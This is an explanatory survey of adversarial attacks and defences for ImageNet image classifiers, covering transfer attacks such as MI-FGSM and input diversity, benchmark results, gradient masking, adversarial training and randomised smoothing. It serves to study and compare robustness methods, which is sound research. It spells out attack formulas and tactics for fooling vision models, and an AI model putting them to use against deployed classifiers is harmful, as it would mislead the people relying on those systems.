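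Some of these networks became standard victims largely because their weights were public. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, downloaded all five networks they studied. The 2017 momentum paper by Dong and colleagues used Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152, along with three adversarially trained Inception models. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, used the same seven, all publicly available. A researcher who reuses a set like this can easily compare a new attack with older ones and has little reason to add newer victims. Many more networks now have public weights. Fenaux and colleagues started their study of 181 models from 81 undefended ImageNet networks in PyTorch's catalogue and 21 defended ones from RobustBench.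 Yet the eight undefended networks in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues still included VGG-16 and Inception v3.

### How an attack crosses from one network to another

An attack that works very well on the surrogate may fail on other networks. The basic iterative method takes many small steps and tends to end at a peak that exists only in the surrogate's loss, much as a model overfits its training data. FGSM instead underfits, because its single large step follows the surrogate's loss too loosely to fool even the surrogate every time. Researchers have found three main ways to get the strength of many steps without the overfitting, and an attacker can combine them.

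The first is momentum. MI-FGSM, the attack with which Dong and colleagues won the 2017 contest, keeps a running total g of the gradients and moves in the direction of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at zero. The decay factor μ, usually 1, sets how much of it carries over to the next step. With μ = 0, the attack reduces to the basic iterative method. The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Dividing by it prevents one step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so the attack cannot exceed its budget.

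Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value, in millionths, is +5 at the first step, −2 at the second and −1 at the third, regardless of how the value has moved. The basic iterative method raises the value once and lowers it twice. With μ = 1, the running totals are 5, 3 and 2, so MI-FGSM raises it all three times. Because MI-FGSM follows the accumulated gradient, it is less likely to stop at a small local peak.

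The second approach transforms the image while computing the gradient. At each step, Xie and colleagues do this with 50% probability, enlarging the image slightly to a random size and placing it at a random position in a 330 × 330 frame with a black border. They compute the gradient from this version but apply the resulting step to the untransformed image. The idea came from training, where programmers randomly crop and resize images to keep a network from overfitting to them. Other researchers had shown that such transformations can make an ordinary adversarial example harmless, so a perturbation that survives them should depend less on the details of one network.

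Xie and colleagues tested both ideas on 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven networks had classified correctly, changing each pixel value by at most 15 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table gives success rates for examples built on Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6% | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.9% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
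| With random resizing | 99.9% | 35.5% | 21.4% |
| With momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| With both | 99.9% | 63.9% | 47.9% |

The four iterative attacks look identical when tested only on the surrogate. The direction of transfer also matters. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the combined attack fooled ResNet-152 in 47.9% of cases. When the two networks were swapped, it fooled Inception v3 in 78.9% of cases.

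The third approach is to attack several surrogates at once, on the theory that a picture that fools all of them exploits something they share with the victim. Liu and colleagues averaged the surrogates' output probabilities and attacked the average as if it came from a single network. Dong and colleagues instead averaged the logits, which are the 1,000 class scores before the network converts them to probabilities:

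l(x) = w₁ · l₁(x) + w₂ · l₂(x) + … + w_K · l_K(x)

Here lₖ(x) are the logits of surrogate k, and the weights w add up to 1. In their tests, averaging the logits worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses. They suggest that logits preserve finer detail about each network's output. However, every step needs a gradient from every surrogate.

### Early evidence from 2016 and 2018

Before 2016, most evidence about transferability came from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues tested transferability on ImageNet with ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 validation images that all five networks classified correctly, so each percentage point below is one image.

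Untargeted examples transferred well. With one network as the surrogate, the main attack fooled each of the others on 61% to 95% of the pictures. GoogLeNet was the worst surrogate, and the highest rate was from VGG-16 to GoogLeNet. Targeted examples always worked on the surrogate, but any other network gave the attacker's chosen label for at most 4% of them.

Liu and colleagues got a different result when they built targeted examples on an ensemble. They held out each of five networks in turn as the victim and built the examples on the other four. The held-out network gave the chosen label for 46% of the pictures when it was ResNet-50, 43% for ResNet-101, 38% for ResNet-152, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The ResNets were probably fooled most often because the ensemble still included the other two ResNets, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relatives in it. Untargeted examples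 built on the ensemble fooled the held-out network at least 94% of the time.

These rates required large perturbations. Liu and colleagues measured the root mean square change per pixel value, which was about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale for single surrogates, about 17 for untargeted ensembles and about 30 for targeted ones. An attack with an L∞ budget of 16 can never exceed 16 on this measure. When they kept the change below 2, their examples still fooled the surrogate but transferred poorly. The study shows that attacks can transfer between large ImageNet networks, but it gives little evidence of how often they do at the budgets researchers use today.

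Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples transfer because different models learn similar weights, in which case the models' gradients should point in similar directions. Liu and colleagues found instead that the gradients of their five networks were almost perpendicular to one another. They then altered a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along VGG-16's gradient and one at random. In the plane defined by these directions, the boundaries of the region that each network classified correctly lay close together, and for all five networks the boundary was closer along VGG-16's gradient than in the random direction. A direction can therefore be harmful to several networks without being the steepest one for all of them, although one photograph is weak evidence for a general explanation of transfer.

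The same plane suggests why targeted attacks are harder. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole plane. A one-step attack searches a single line, so it will usually miss the attacker's chosen label. Su and colleagues later found that targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time in every setting they tried, even with full access to the network, and that a larger step lowered the success rate.

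Su and colleagues extended the comparison to 18 networks from seven design families, giving 306 surrogate-victim pairs. They drew 1,000 validation images and excluded those that the network under attack had misclassified. Only 327 of the 1,000 images were classified correctly by all 18 networks, and the results on that subset were consistent with the main ones. Examples built on VGG networks transferred very well to all the others, while most examples built on other networks transferred only within their own family. Su and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this pattern to work out what kind of network an unknown system runs.

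The family pattern seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which VGG-16 examples fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often (83%) than examples from the other two ResNets did (82% and 79%). The size of the perturbations may explain part of the difference. If a change already fools most networks most of the time, using a surrogate from the same family can't raise the success rate much. The 2016 comparison also used VGG-16 as its surrogate, and VGG is the one family that Su and colleagues describe as an exception.

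Their other main finding concerns accuracy. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool it and compared its size with the network's error rate on clean images. The more accurate networks generally needed smaller perturbations, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

smallest perturbation ≈ a + b · log(classification error)

Under this pattern, halving the error from 40% to 20% reduces robustness as much as halving it again to 10%. Networks of different sizes within the same family had similar robustness, so design seemed to matter more than size. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper versions were slightly more robust under the L∞ norm.

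Not every network follows the trend the formula describes. One version of MobileNet, a family of small networks for phones, had a top-1 accuracy of only 59.1% and was still among the easiest to attack. The 18 networks also differ in age, input size and training, so the comparison can't show that accuracy itself causes the weakness. The differences in robustness are small in practice, because none of these networks withstands a white-box attack.

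### A ranking that depends on the victim

The largest recent comparison of transfer attacks is the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues on the 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images. By default, they build the adversarial examples on ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table shows how often seven of the attacks fool two older convolutional networks and two transformers.

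| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| PI-FGSM | 74.9% | 57.9% | 20.6% | 16.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 31.9% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 81.9% | 70.9% | 46.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

MI-FGSM fools VGG-16 four times as often as ViT, so the attack can look strong or weak depending on which network a paper tests. GRA (gradient relevance attack) does much better on every network. It averages the gradients at several points near the current image, rather than relying on the gradient at one point, and dampens changes that keep reversing direction from one step to the next. Its advantage over MI-FGSM is about 27 percentage points on VGG-16 and about 43 on Swin, so a test on VGG-16 alone would understate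 the improvement.

The choice of network can also change how the attacks rank. PI-FGSM takes oversized steps and spreads whatever exceeds the perturbation budget over the surrounding pixels. VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using the average gradient at nearby inputs. PI-FGSM's success rate is about four points higher on VGG-16, and the two are level on Inception v3. On Swin, a newer network, VMI-FGSM succeeds more than two and a half times as often as PI-FGSM. PI-FGSM also falls behind the plain momentum attack there, though it beats that attack by 17 points on VGG-16.

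Two attacks built on a ViT surrogate, ATA and ATT, rank differently depending on the network attacked. ATA fools VGG-16 87.0% of the time but Swin only 8.4%, while ATT fools VGG-16 79.7% of the time and Swin 81.6%. ViT and Swin are both transformers, so ATA's low rate on Swin shows that a shared basic design does not guarantee transfer.

Adding surrogates of the same kind only partly solves the problem. When Wang and colleagues built examples on four convolutional networks together, the basic ensemble attack fooled Swin 65.3% of the time and ViT 32.2%. Both rates are more than double those of MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 alone, but GRA achieves higher rates with that single surrogate. An attacker can also exploit the surrogate's design. The skip gradient method gives more weight to the gradient that flows through ResNet's skip connections, which raises success from 57.9% to 73.2% on VGG-16 and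 from 28.1% to 41.9% on Swin.

The strongest attack in the table almost removes the differences between victims. OPS, which combines many image transformations with random perturbations, fools even ViT 90.6% of the time. This suggests that much of ViT's apparent resistance to older attacks came from how poorly those attacks transferred from a convolutional surrogate. Targeted attacks also transfer better than they used to. L2T, which searches for the best image transformations at each step, makes Swin output the chosen label 84.3% of the time and ViT 41.5%, using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and 300 steps instead of ten.

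Some of the progress comes from extra computation. All the untargeted attacks in the table except FGSM take ten steps, but a step can require one gradient or many, so Wang and colleagues advise researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. They also found that several newer gradient-based methods do worse than the older VMI-FGSM, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers. Because methods of different types can be combined, they recommend comparing each attack mainly with others of its own type and testing it on a mix of convolutional networks, transformers and defended models.

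Wang and colleagues also recommend using the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, by choosing the setting weights="DEFAULT". These weights come from an improved training procedure with stronger data augmentation (more random alteration of the training photographs), and Wang and colleagues report that networks with them are more robust. A new attack tested on the old weights may therefore look better than it would against the version of ResNet that people now download by default. However, results on the new weights are not directly comparable with older results, and "default" may refer to different weights after the next update, so a paper should name the exact set of weights as well as the network.

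They also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them. These files store colour values in whole steps, so they cannot hold a change of 1.6 steps, for example. Some published success rates were therefore measured on images that an attacker could not have saved without altering them.

### Adversarially trained surrogates and victims

Transfer attacks succeed far less often against adversarially trained networks than against the ordinary ones discussed so far. Xie and colleagues used an ordinary Inception v3 as the surrogate, and the combination of momentum and resizing fooled an undefended Inception v4 63.9% of the time but an adversarially trained Inception v3 only 14.3%. *RobustBlack* repeated this kind of test with newer attacks at the smaller budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an undefended network but only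 2.17% against a defence from 2020.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues counts every wrong answer as a success, including errors that the network would have made without an attack. This helps explain why even the basic iterative method scores 39.7% against the adversarially trained victim. FGSM scores 40.0% and MI-FGSM 40.6%. These three attacks differ much more on other victims, so their similar rates here suggest that the network would have made most of these errors anyway. GRA reaches 49.7%, so it probably adds about ten points. The highest rate for this victim, 70.8%, comes from DRA, which first retrains the surrogate.

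*RobustBlack* replaced ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones and found that success against robust victims rose by between six and seven percentage points on average. The success rate of one attack, GHOST, rose from 0.53% to 8.16% against a robust Swin. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change lowered success by about 35 points on average, and GHOST's rate fell from 49.36% to 17.95%.

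Defences that contain an ordinary, undefended network have a related weakness. *RobustBlack* tested a defence that combines a robust network with an ordinary one. This defence ranked second among the paper's models under AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older adversarially trained networks. This is probably because adversarial examples built on an ordinary surrogate still work against the ordinary half of the combination.

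Fenaux and colleagues confirmed the matching effect on a larger scale in November 2025. With the same budget of 4/255, they ran each of nine attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images against 68 undefended and 17 defended victims. The table shows the average increase in the victims' error rate, in percentage points. The defended surrogate has the median robustness among the defended models they had collected.

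| | Undefended victims | Defended victims |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogates | +33.2 | +1.7 |
| Defended surrogate | +8.2 | +4.2 |

Transfer attacks work best when the surrogate matches the victim, with a defended surrogate for a defended victim and an undefended one for an undefended victim, though the gain against defended victims is small in absolute terms. The defended surrogate's degree of robustness hardly matters, since the least robust one added 3.4 points to the error of defended victims and the most robust one added 4.4. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated transfer attacks on defended models because they used only undefended surrogates. LGV is an exception, because it added about 31 points to the error of undefended victims even with a defended surrogate. It first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which probably undoes much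 of the adversarial training.

If matching the surrogate to the target helps an attacker, a company might benefit from hiding whether its model is defended. Using game theory, Fenaux and colleagues estimated that secrecy improves the defender's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.18 percentage points when the attacker can choose both the attack and the surrogate. To get that benefit, the defender would have to use an undefended model about 12% of the time, which would expose it to white-box and query attacks not included in the estimate.

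A month later, *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reached a different conclusion. The study used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of 36 network designs, including both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The transfer test used eight surrogates, 16 larger victims and 2,000 validation images, with a budget of 16. The attack, MIG, averages the gradient over copies of the picture that range from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

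| | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The studies agree that robust victims are most vulnerable to examples from robust surrogates, but they disagree about ordinary victims. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates also work better on these, while *RobustBlack* and Fenaux and colleagues found that they work much worse. The victims' initial errors can't explain the disagreement, because each column compares both kinds of surrogate on the same victims.

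Awad and colleagues attribute their result to the features the networks respond to. They mapped which pixels most influenced DenseNet-121's classification of an ostrich picture. The ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs. Disrupting features like the head, body and legs should affect many networks, since all of them need to recognise an ostrich. This is plausible, but if it were the whole explanation, robust surrogates should have had the same advantage in the other two studies.

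The difference in budget may explain the disagreement. An adversarially trained surrogate is fooled only by changes to fairly large and meaningful features, and a budget of 16/255 leaves far more room for those than a budget of 4/255. The strength of the training may also matter. Awad and colleagues trained with perturbations of only 2/255, and none of their networks kept more than 19% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255. The robust victims in *RobustBlack* kept between 25% and 60% under the stronger AutoAttack at the same budget, and that paper distinguishes mildly robust models from highly robust ones when it compares its findings with earlier work. A mildly robust surrogate may still share enough with ordinary networks for its examples to transfer to them. Because the studies differ in budget, training and attacks, they don't show which difference matters most. Running the same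 attacks at both budgets, on surrogates trained at several strengths, could separate the effects.

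## Which defences survived the move to ImageNet?

Between 2016 and 2019 researchers proposed many defences for ImageNet classifiers, and most failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. The two approaches that held up were adversarial training against a strong enough attack and randomised smoothing, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the image. Today's best classifiers score much higher than the ones from those years.

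### Why ImageNet is a harder test

A defence against untargeted attacks has to keep each image out of every wrong class, including the nearest. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, while ImageNet has 999, and some ImageNet classes, such as similar dog breeds, look almost the same.

An attacker also has more values to change on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many. If a network behaved like a weighted sum, changing every value by the same ε would shift its output 49 times as far. Researchers usually set a smaller ε on ImageNet (4/255 instead of 8/255), but that offsets only a small part of the difference.

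Small datasets can also offer shortcuts. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding every MNIST pixel to black or white makes a classifier about as robust as adversarial training does. No comparably simple fix works for photographs.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. Every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass, so adversarial training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or roughly four times as much for three steps and 31 times for 30. Going through the 1.28 million training photographs 110 times takes about 141 million passes in ordinary training, counting one per photograph, and about 4.4 billion with a 30-step attack.

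### One-step training and label leaking

Researchers first tried adversarial training with one-step attacks because it only doubles the training computation. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception v3 network on 50 machines and replaced half of each batch with adversarial examples, mostly made with a single step towards the class the network considered least likely. They drew a new perturbation budget for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, because a network trained at one fixed budget resisted only that budget. The table shows top-1 accuracy on the validation images, with budgets on the same scale.

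| Training | Attack in the test | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step, least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | The same | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| One step, least likely class | Many steps, least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues reported that their defended network was almost as accurate against the attack used in training as on clean photographs. Against a multi-step attack with a perturbation budget of 16, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, barely above the 0.7% of an undefended network. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation and did not make the network robust.

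In the last row, the network is more accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and a single step changes the picture in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Attacks with several steps produce more varied perturbations, and the effect disappears. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing with one-step attacks that use the true label, and suggest using the network's own prediction instead.

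They saw no leaking when the attack did not use the true label. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, did see leaking with such attacks. They suggest that one-step training can reverse the gradient, so that a step meant to raise the loss lowers it slightly. If so, the attack has stopped working, and the network may not be using a hidden label.

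### Gradient masking and ensemble adversarial training

Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step adversarial examples rarely transfer between networks, and concluded that their network had some indirect protection against attackers without access to it. Tramèr and colleagues tested the same network and found it less robust than it had seemed. Its error rate was 26.6% on one-step examples built on the network itself, but 36.3% on those built on an ordinary Inception v4. An attacker with full access could also use the Inception v4 examples, so a white-box attack should never do worse than an attack without access.

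The explanation is gradient masking. One-step training can reach a low loss by making the network robust, so that no permitted change does much harm, or by making the loss surface bend so sharply near each photograph that the gradient there no longer points towards the harmful changes. In the second case, the one-step attack produces weak examples, which the network classifies correctly, so training has no errors to correct. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss found by a multi-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the defended version.

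A random step gets the attacker past the sharply curved part of the loss surface near the original image. Tramèr and colleagues used half of a perturbation budget of 16 to move every pixel value up or down at random, and the other half to take one gradient step from there. This raised the defended network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the original image.

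Masking can arise because the network being trained also determines how strong the attack on it is. Ensemble adversarial training weakens this link by generating some of the adversarial examples on other networks, whose weights stay fixed. For Inception-ResNet v2, the strongest of 20 transfer attacks caused an error rate of 44.4% without a defence, 34.5% after one-step adversarial training and 27.0% after ensemble training. Ensemble training raised the error on clean photographs only from 19.6% to 20.2%.

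Tramèr and colleagues claimed that ensemble adversarial training gave robustness only against attackers without access to the model. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) found that a network trained this way had 1.3% accuracy under white-box attacks with many steps. They also built adversarial examples on a network trained against a ten-step attack, and these examples lowered the black-box accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%.

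The released networks still became the standard defended targets for testing attacks. Many of the leading defences in the NIPS 2017 contest used one of them, and so did the momentum paper and many later studies of transfer attacks. A high success rate against these networks is therefore weak evidence that an attack works on a network with multi-step adversarial training.

### Defences that alter the picture first

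Other researchers left the network alone and processed the picture before classifying it, hoping to destroy the perturbation. Guo and colleagues tried cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression and fewer colour levels. They also tried deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, or rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean photographs. Their strongest defences kept accuracy above 60%. Another team enlarged each picture to a random size and padded it at random. Under their strongest attack, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the pictures it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as computationally impossible.

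Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, carried out such an attack, which required two techniques. On 1,000 random images, they reduced the accuracy of both the randomised network and the strongest of the other defences to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded.

The first deals with processing that has no useful gradient. Rounding colours to fewer levels, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns nothing. But the processed picture g(x) looks much like the original x, because otherwise the classifier could not recognise it. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the picture forward through the processing and, on the way back, treated the processing as if it had changed nothing:

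∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ the gradient of f at the point g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still gets where it needs to go.

The second technique deals with randomness, since a gradient computed for one random resizing may be useless for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, so that the perturbation had to work for most of them. They counted an attack as successful only if the randomised network misclassified the picture ten times out of ten.

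The two picture-altering defences were among nine at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine depended on gradients failing, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two, which they could not break, were forms of adversarial training, and the evidence for both came from CIFAR-10. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that Uesato and colleagues pushed both picture-altering defences and the denoiser that won the 2017 contest below 1% accuracy, using untargeted attacks at a budget of only 2/255.

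### Adversarial logit pairing

Nobody had yet shown that multi-step adversarial training worked on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues trained Inception v3 against a ten-step targeted attack, using 53 graphics processors (GPUs) for about six days. At a budget of 16/255 the network kept only 3.9% accuracy. They then added a term to the loss:

total loss = J + λ · (1/m) · Σ D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

Logit pairing adds a penalty to the usual adversarial training loss, which is averaged over clean and altered photographs. The penalty is the distance between the network's logits for a clean photograph and for its altered version, averaged over all pairs and multiplied by a constant that sets its weight. Ordinary adversarial training only trains the network to put both versions in the same class, while logit pairing also trains it to give them similar logits. Accuracy rose to 27.9%, the highest published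 figure at the time.

Kannan and colleagues' defence, adversarial logit pairing, was broken after four months. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) took the defence's own test code and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 100, which already lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave 98.6% of the images the attacker's chosen label. Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten steps. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual photographs, the surface was sometimes bumpier than for an undefended network. The attack took longer but still succeeded.

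Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. Strictly, then, the retest refutes only claims about the released models. Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the training method. The attack pushed each picture towards a particular wrong class instead of searching for the most harmful change, so training never covered the worst case.

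### Feature denoising, and why targeted scores look better

The training set-up probably explains the 3.9% result that made plain adversarial training look hopeless on ImageNet. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a plain ResNet-101 using only adversarial examples, generated with a 30-step attack. It kept 49.7% accuracy under a ten-step targeted attack at the same perturbation budget. The networks and other details also differed, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

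Their own addition addresses what happens inside the network. A perturbation that is tiny in the pixels grows from layer to layer, until the activation maps light up in parts of the picture where there is nothing relevant. Xie and colleagues inserted blocks that smooth these maps. The best version replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

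The weight w is large when two positions have similar features, and C scales the result. The calculation is similar to attention in a transformer. Smoothing can erase useful detail, so the block passes the result through a small trained filter and adds the output to the original features.

Four such blocks raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-152 from 52.5% to 55.7% under ten attack steps, and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000. Most of the robustness therefore came from adversarial training. The network with the blocks classified only 65.3% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 79.1% for the same design without adversarial training.

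These attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker had to make the network predict a randomly chosen class. For a photograph of a terrier, only 119 of the 999 possible targets are other dog breeds, and the network may still label the photograph "terrier" when an attack falls short of a more distant target. A 42.6% score against randomly targeted attacks therefore can't be compared with a score against untargeted ones, even at the same budget.

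In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran an untargeted attack on the published denoising network, using the first 1,000 test images. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the network kept 7.5% accuracy, while one with plain adversarial training kept 6.3%. Their targeted attack reached its chosen class on only 38% of the images. When they retrained both kinds of network for a budget of 4/255, the denoising blocks no longer helped (38.9% accuracy with them, 39.7% without). They also suspect that 16/255 is too large a budget, because the altered photographs contained visible parts of other objects.

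Kannan and colleagues had chosen targeted tests because confusing two similar breeds is hardly a meaningful error. They were following advice that Athalye and colleagues had given for judging attacks. A targeted attack is harder to carry out, so success with one is better evidence of the attack's strength. But resisting only targeted attacks is a weaker claim for a defence, as Athalye and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues both point out.

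### Making adversarial training affordable

Xie and colleagues needed 128 GPUs, which few university groups had. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also compute them for the pixels with almost no extra computation. Their "free" method uses both sets of gradients to update the weights and the perturbation at the same time. It repeats this m times on each batch so that the perturbation can grow over several steps, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m to keep the total computation the same.

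A ResNet-50 given free adversarial training, with each minibatch repeated four times (m = 4) and a perturbation budget of 2/255, kept 43.4% accuracy under an untargeted 50-step attack, compared with about 0.05% for an ordinarily trained one. Clean accuracy fell from 76.0% to 64.4%. Fewer repeats preserved more clean accuracy but made the model less robust. At 4/255, free training gave 31.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 36.4% for standard adversarial training against a two-step attack, but the standard method took 3.5 times as long.

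*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) went back to FGSM, the attack that had failed in 2016, with two changes. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, and its step is 1.25 times the budget, with anything outside the budget clipped off. This matched free training's robust accuracy at 2/255 (43.4% against 43.3%) and came within a point of it at 4/255 (30.2% against 31.1%). Clean accuracy was lower than free training's, by 3.5 points at 2/255 and 5 points at 4/255.

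| Training | Network | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, with logit pairing | Inception v3 | 53 P100 GPUs | about 6 days |
| 30 steps | ResNet-152 | 128 V100 GPUs | about 52 hours |
| Free | ResNet-50 | 4 P100 GPUs | under 50 hours |
| Fast | ResNet-50 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti GPUs | 12 hours |

The rows differ in network and hardware, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Much of the gain in the last row comes from tricks that also speed up ordinary training, such as starting with smaller images, using lower-precision arithmetic and varying the learning rate. With these, Wong and colleagues needed only 15 passes through the dataset.

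Fast training can fail through what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD on the training images suddenly drops to zero. On CIFAR-10, their method kept 46.1% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255. When they started from the unaltered picture instead of a random point, or used a step of twice the budget, accuracy fell to 0%. They think the training examples have to cover the whole range of permitted changes. FGSM from the unaltered picture moves every value by exactly the budget, so the network is never trained on anything in between. The half-random attack of Tramèr and colleagues has a similar gap, because its two equal moves either cancel out or add up to the full budget. One precaution that takes little compute is to run PGD on a few training images periodically and stop training when accuracy collapses.

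Qin and colleagues instead made masking itself part of the loss. Their method looks for the permitted change δ at which the loss L differs most from a straight-line prediction, and penalises the difference:

γ = max over δ of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |

"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" trains a network to keep γ small, where γ is the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation near an input. When γ is small, the gradient is a good guide to how the loss changes nearby. Two gradient steps were enough to find δ, the perturbation used to estimate γ, and training a ResNet-152 on 128 TPU cores took 7 hours, compared with 36 for standard adversarial training. Under a strong untargeted attack with perturbations of up to 4/255, the network classified 47.0% of images correctly, compared with 39.7% for standard adversarial training.

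### What the failures had in common

Each defence that failed had made the model's errors harder to find without removing them, and the attack used to test it missed them. Some attacks took one step when they needed many, or ten when they needed hundreds. Others relied on a gradient that the defence's processing had destroyed, or accounted for too few of its random draws.

Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that anyone can check, and two of them were visible in the early ImageNet results. A larger budget should help the attacker, but the one-step network of 2016 was slightly more accurate at a budget of 8 than at 2. A white-box attack should be at least as strong as a transferred one, but on the same network it was weaker. The other symptoms are one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, random guessing that finds errors gradient-based attacks miss, and attacks that sometimes fail even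 with no limit on how much they can change the picture.

Multi-step adversarial training holds up better when attacks run for more steps. When Shafahi and colleagues doubled the attack on their network from 50 to 100 steps, accuracy stayed at 43.4%, though such tests cannot rule out a more effective attack.

### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence relies on a proof, rather than a test attack, to show that no permitted change to the input can alter the network's answer. A computer can sometimes work this out exactly for small networks, as Wong and colleagues did for small MNIST classifiers, but the calculation is too large for networks trained on bigger datasets.

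Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter avoided the problem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method never looks inside the network. It adds random noise to the picture many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each colour value. If the winning class gets a share of at least p_A and every other class gets at most p_B, no change with an L2 size below R can alter the answer:

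R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the shares can't change much, whatever the network does.

Suppose σ is 0.5, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels at least 90% of the copies "terrier". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, moves each one by less than half the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

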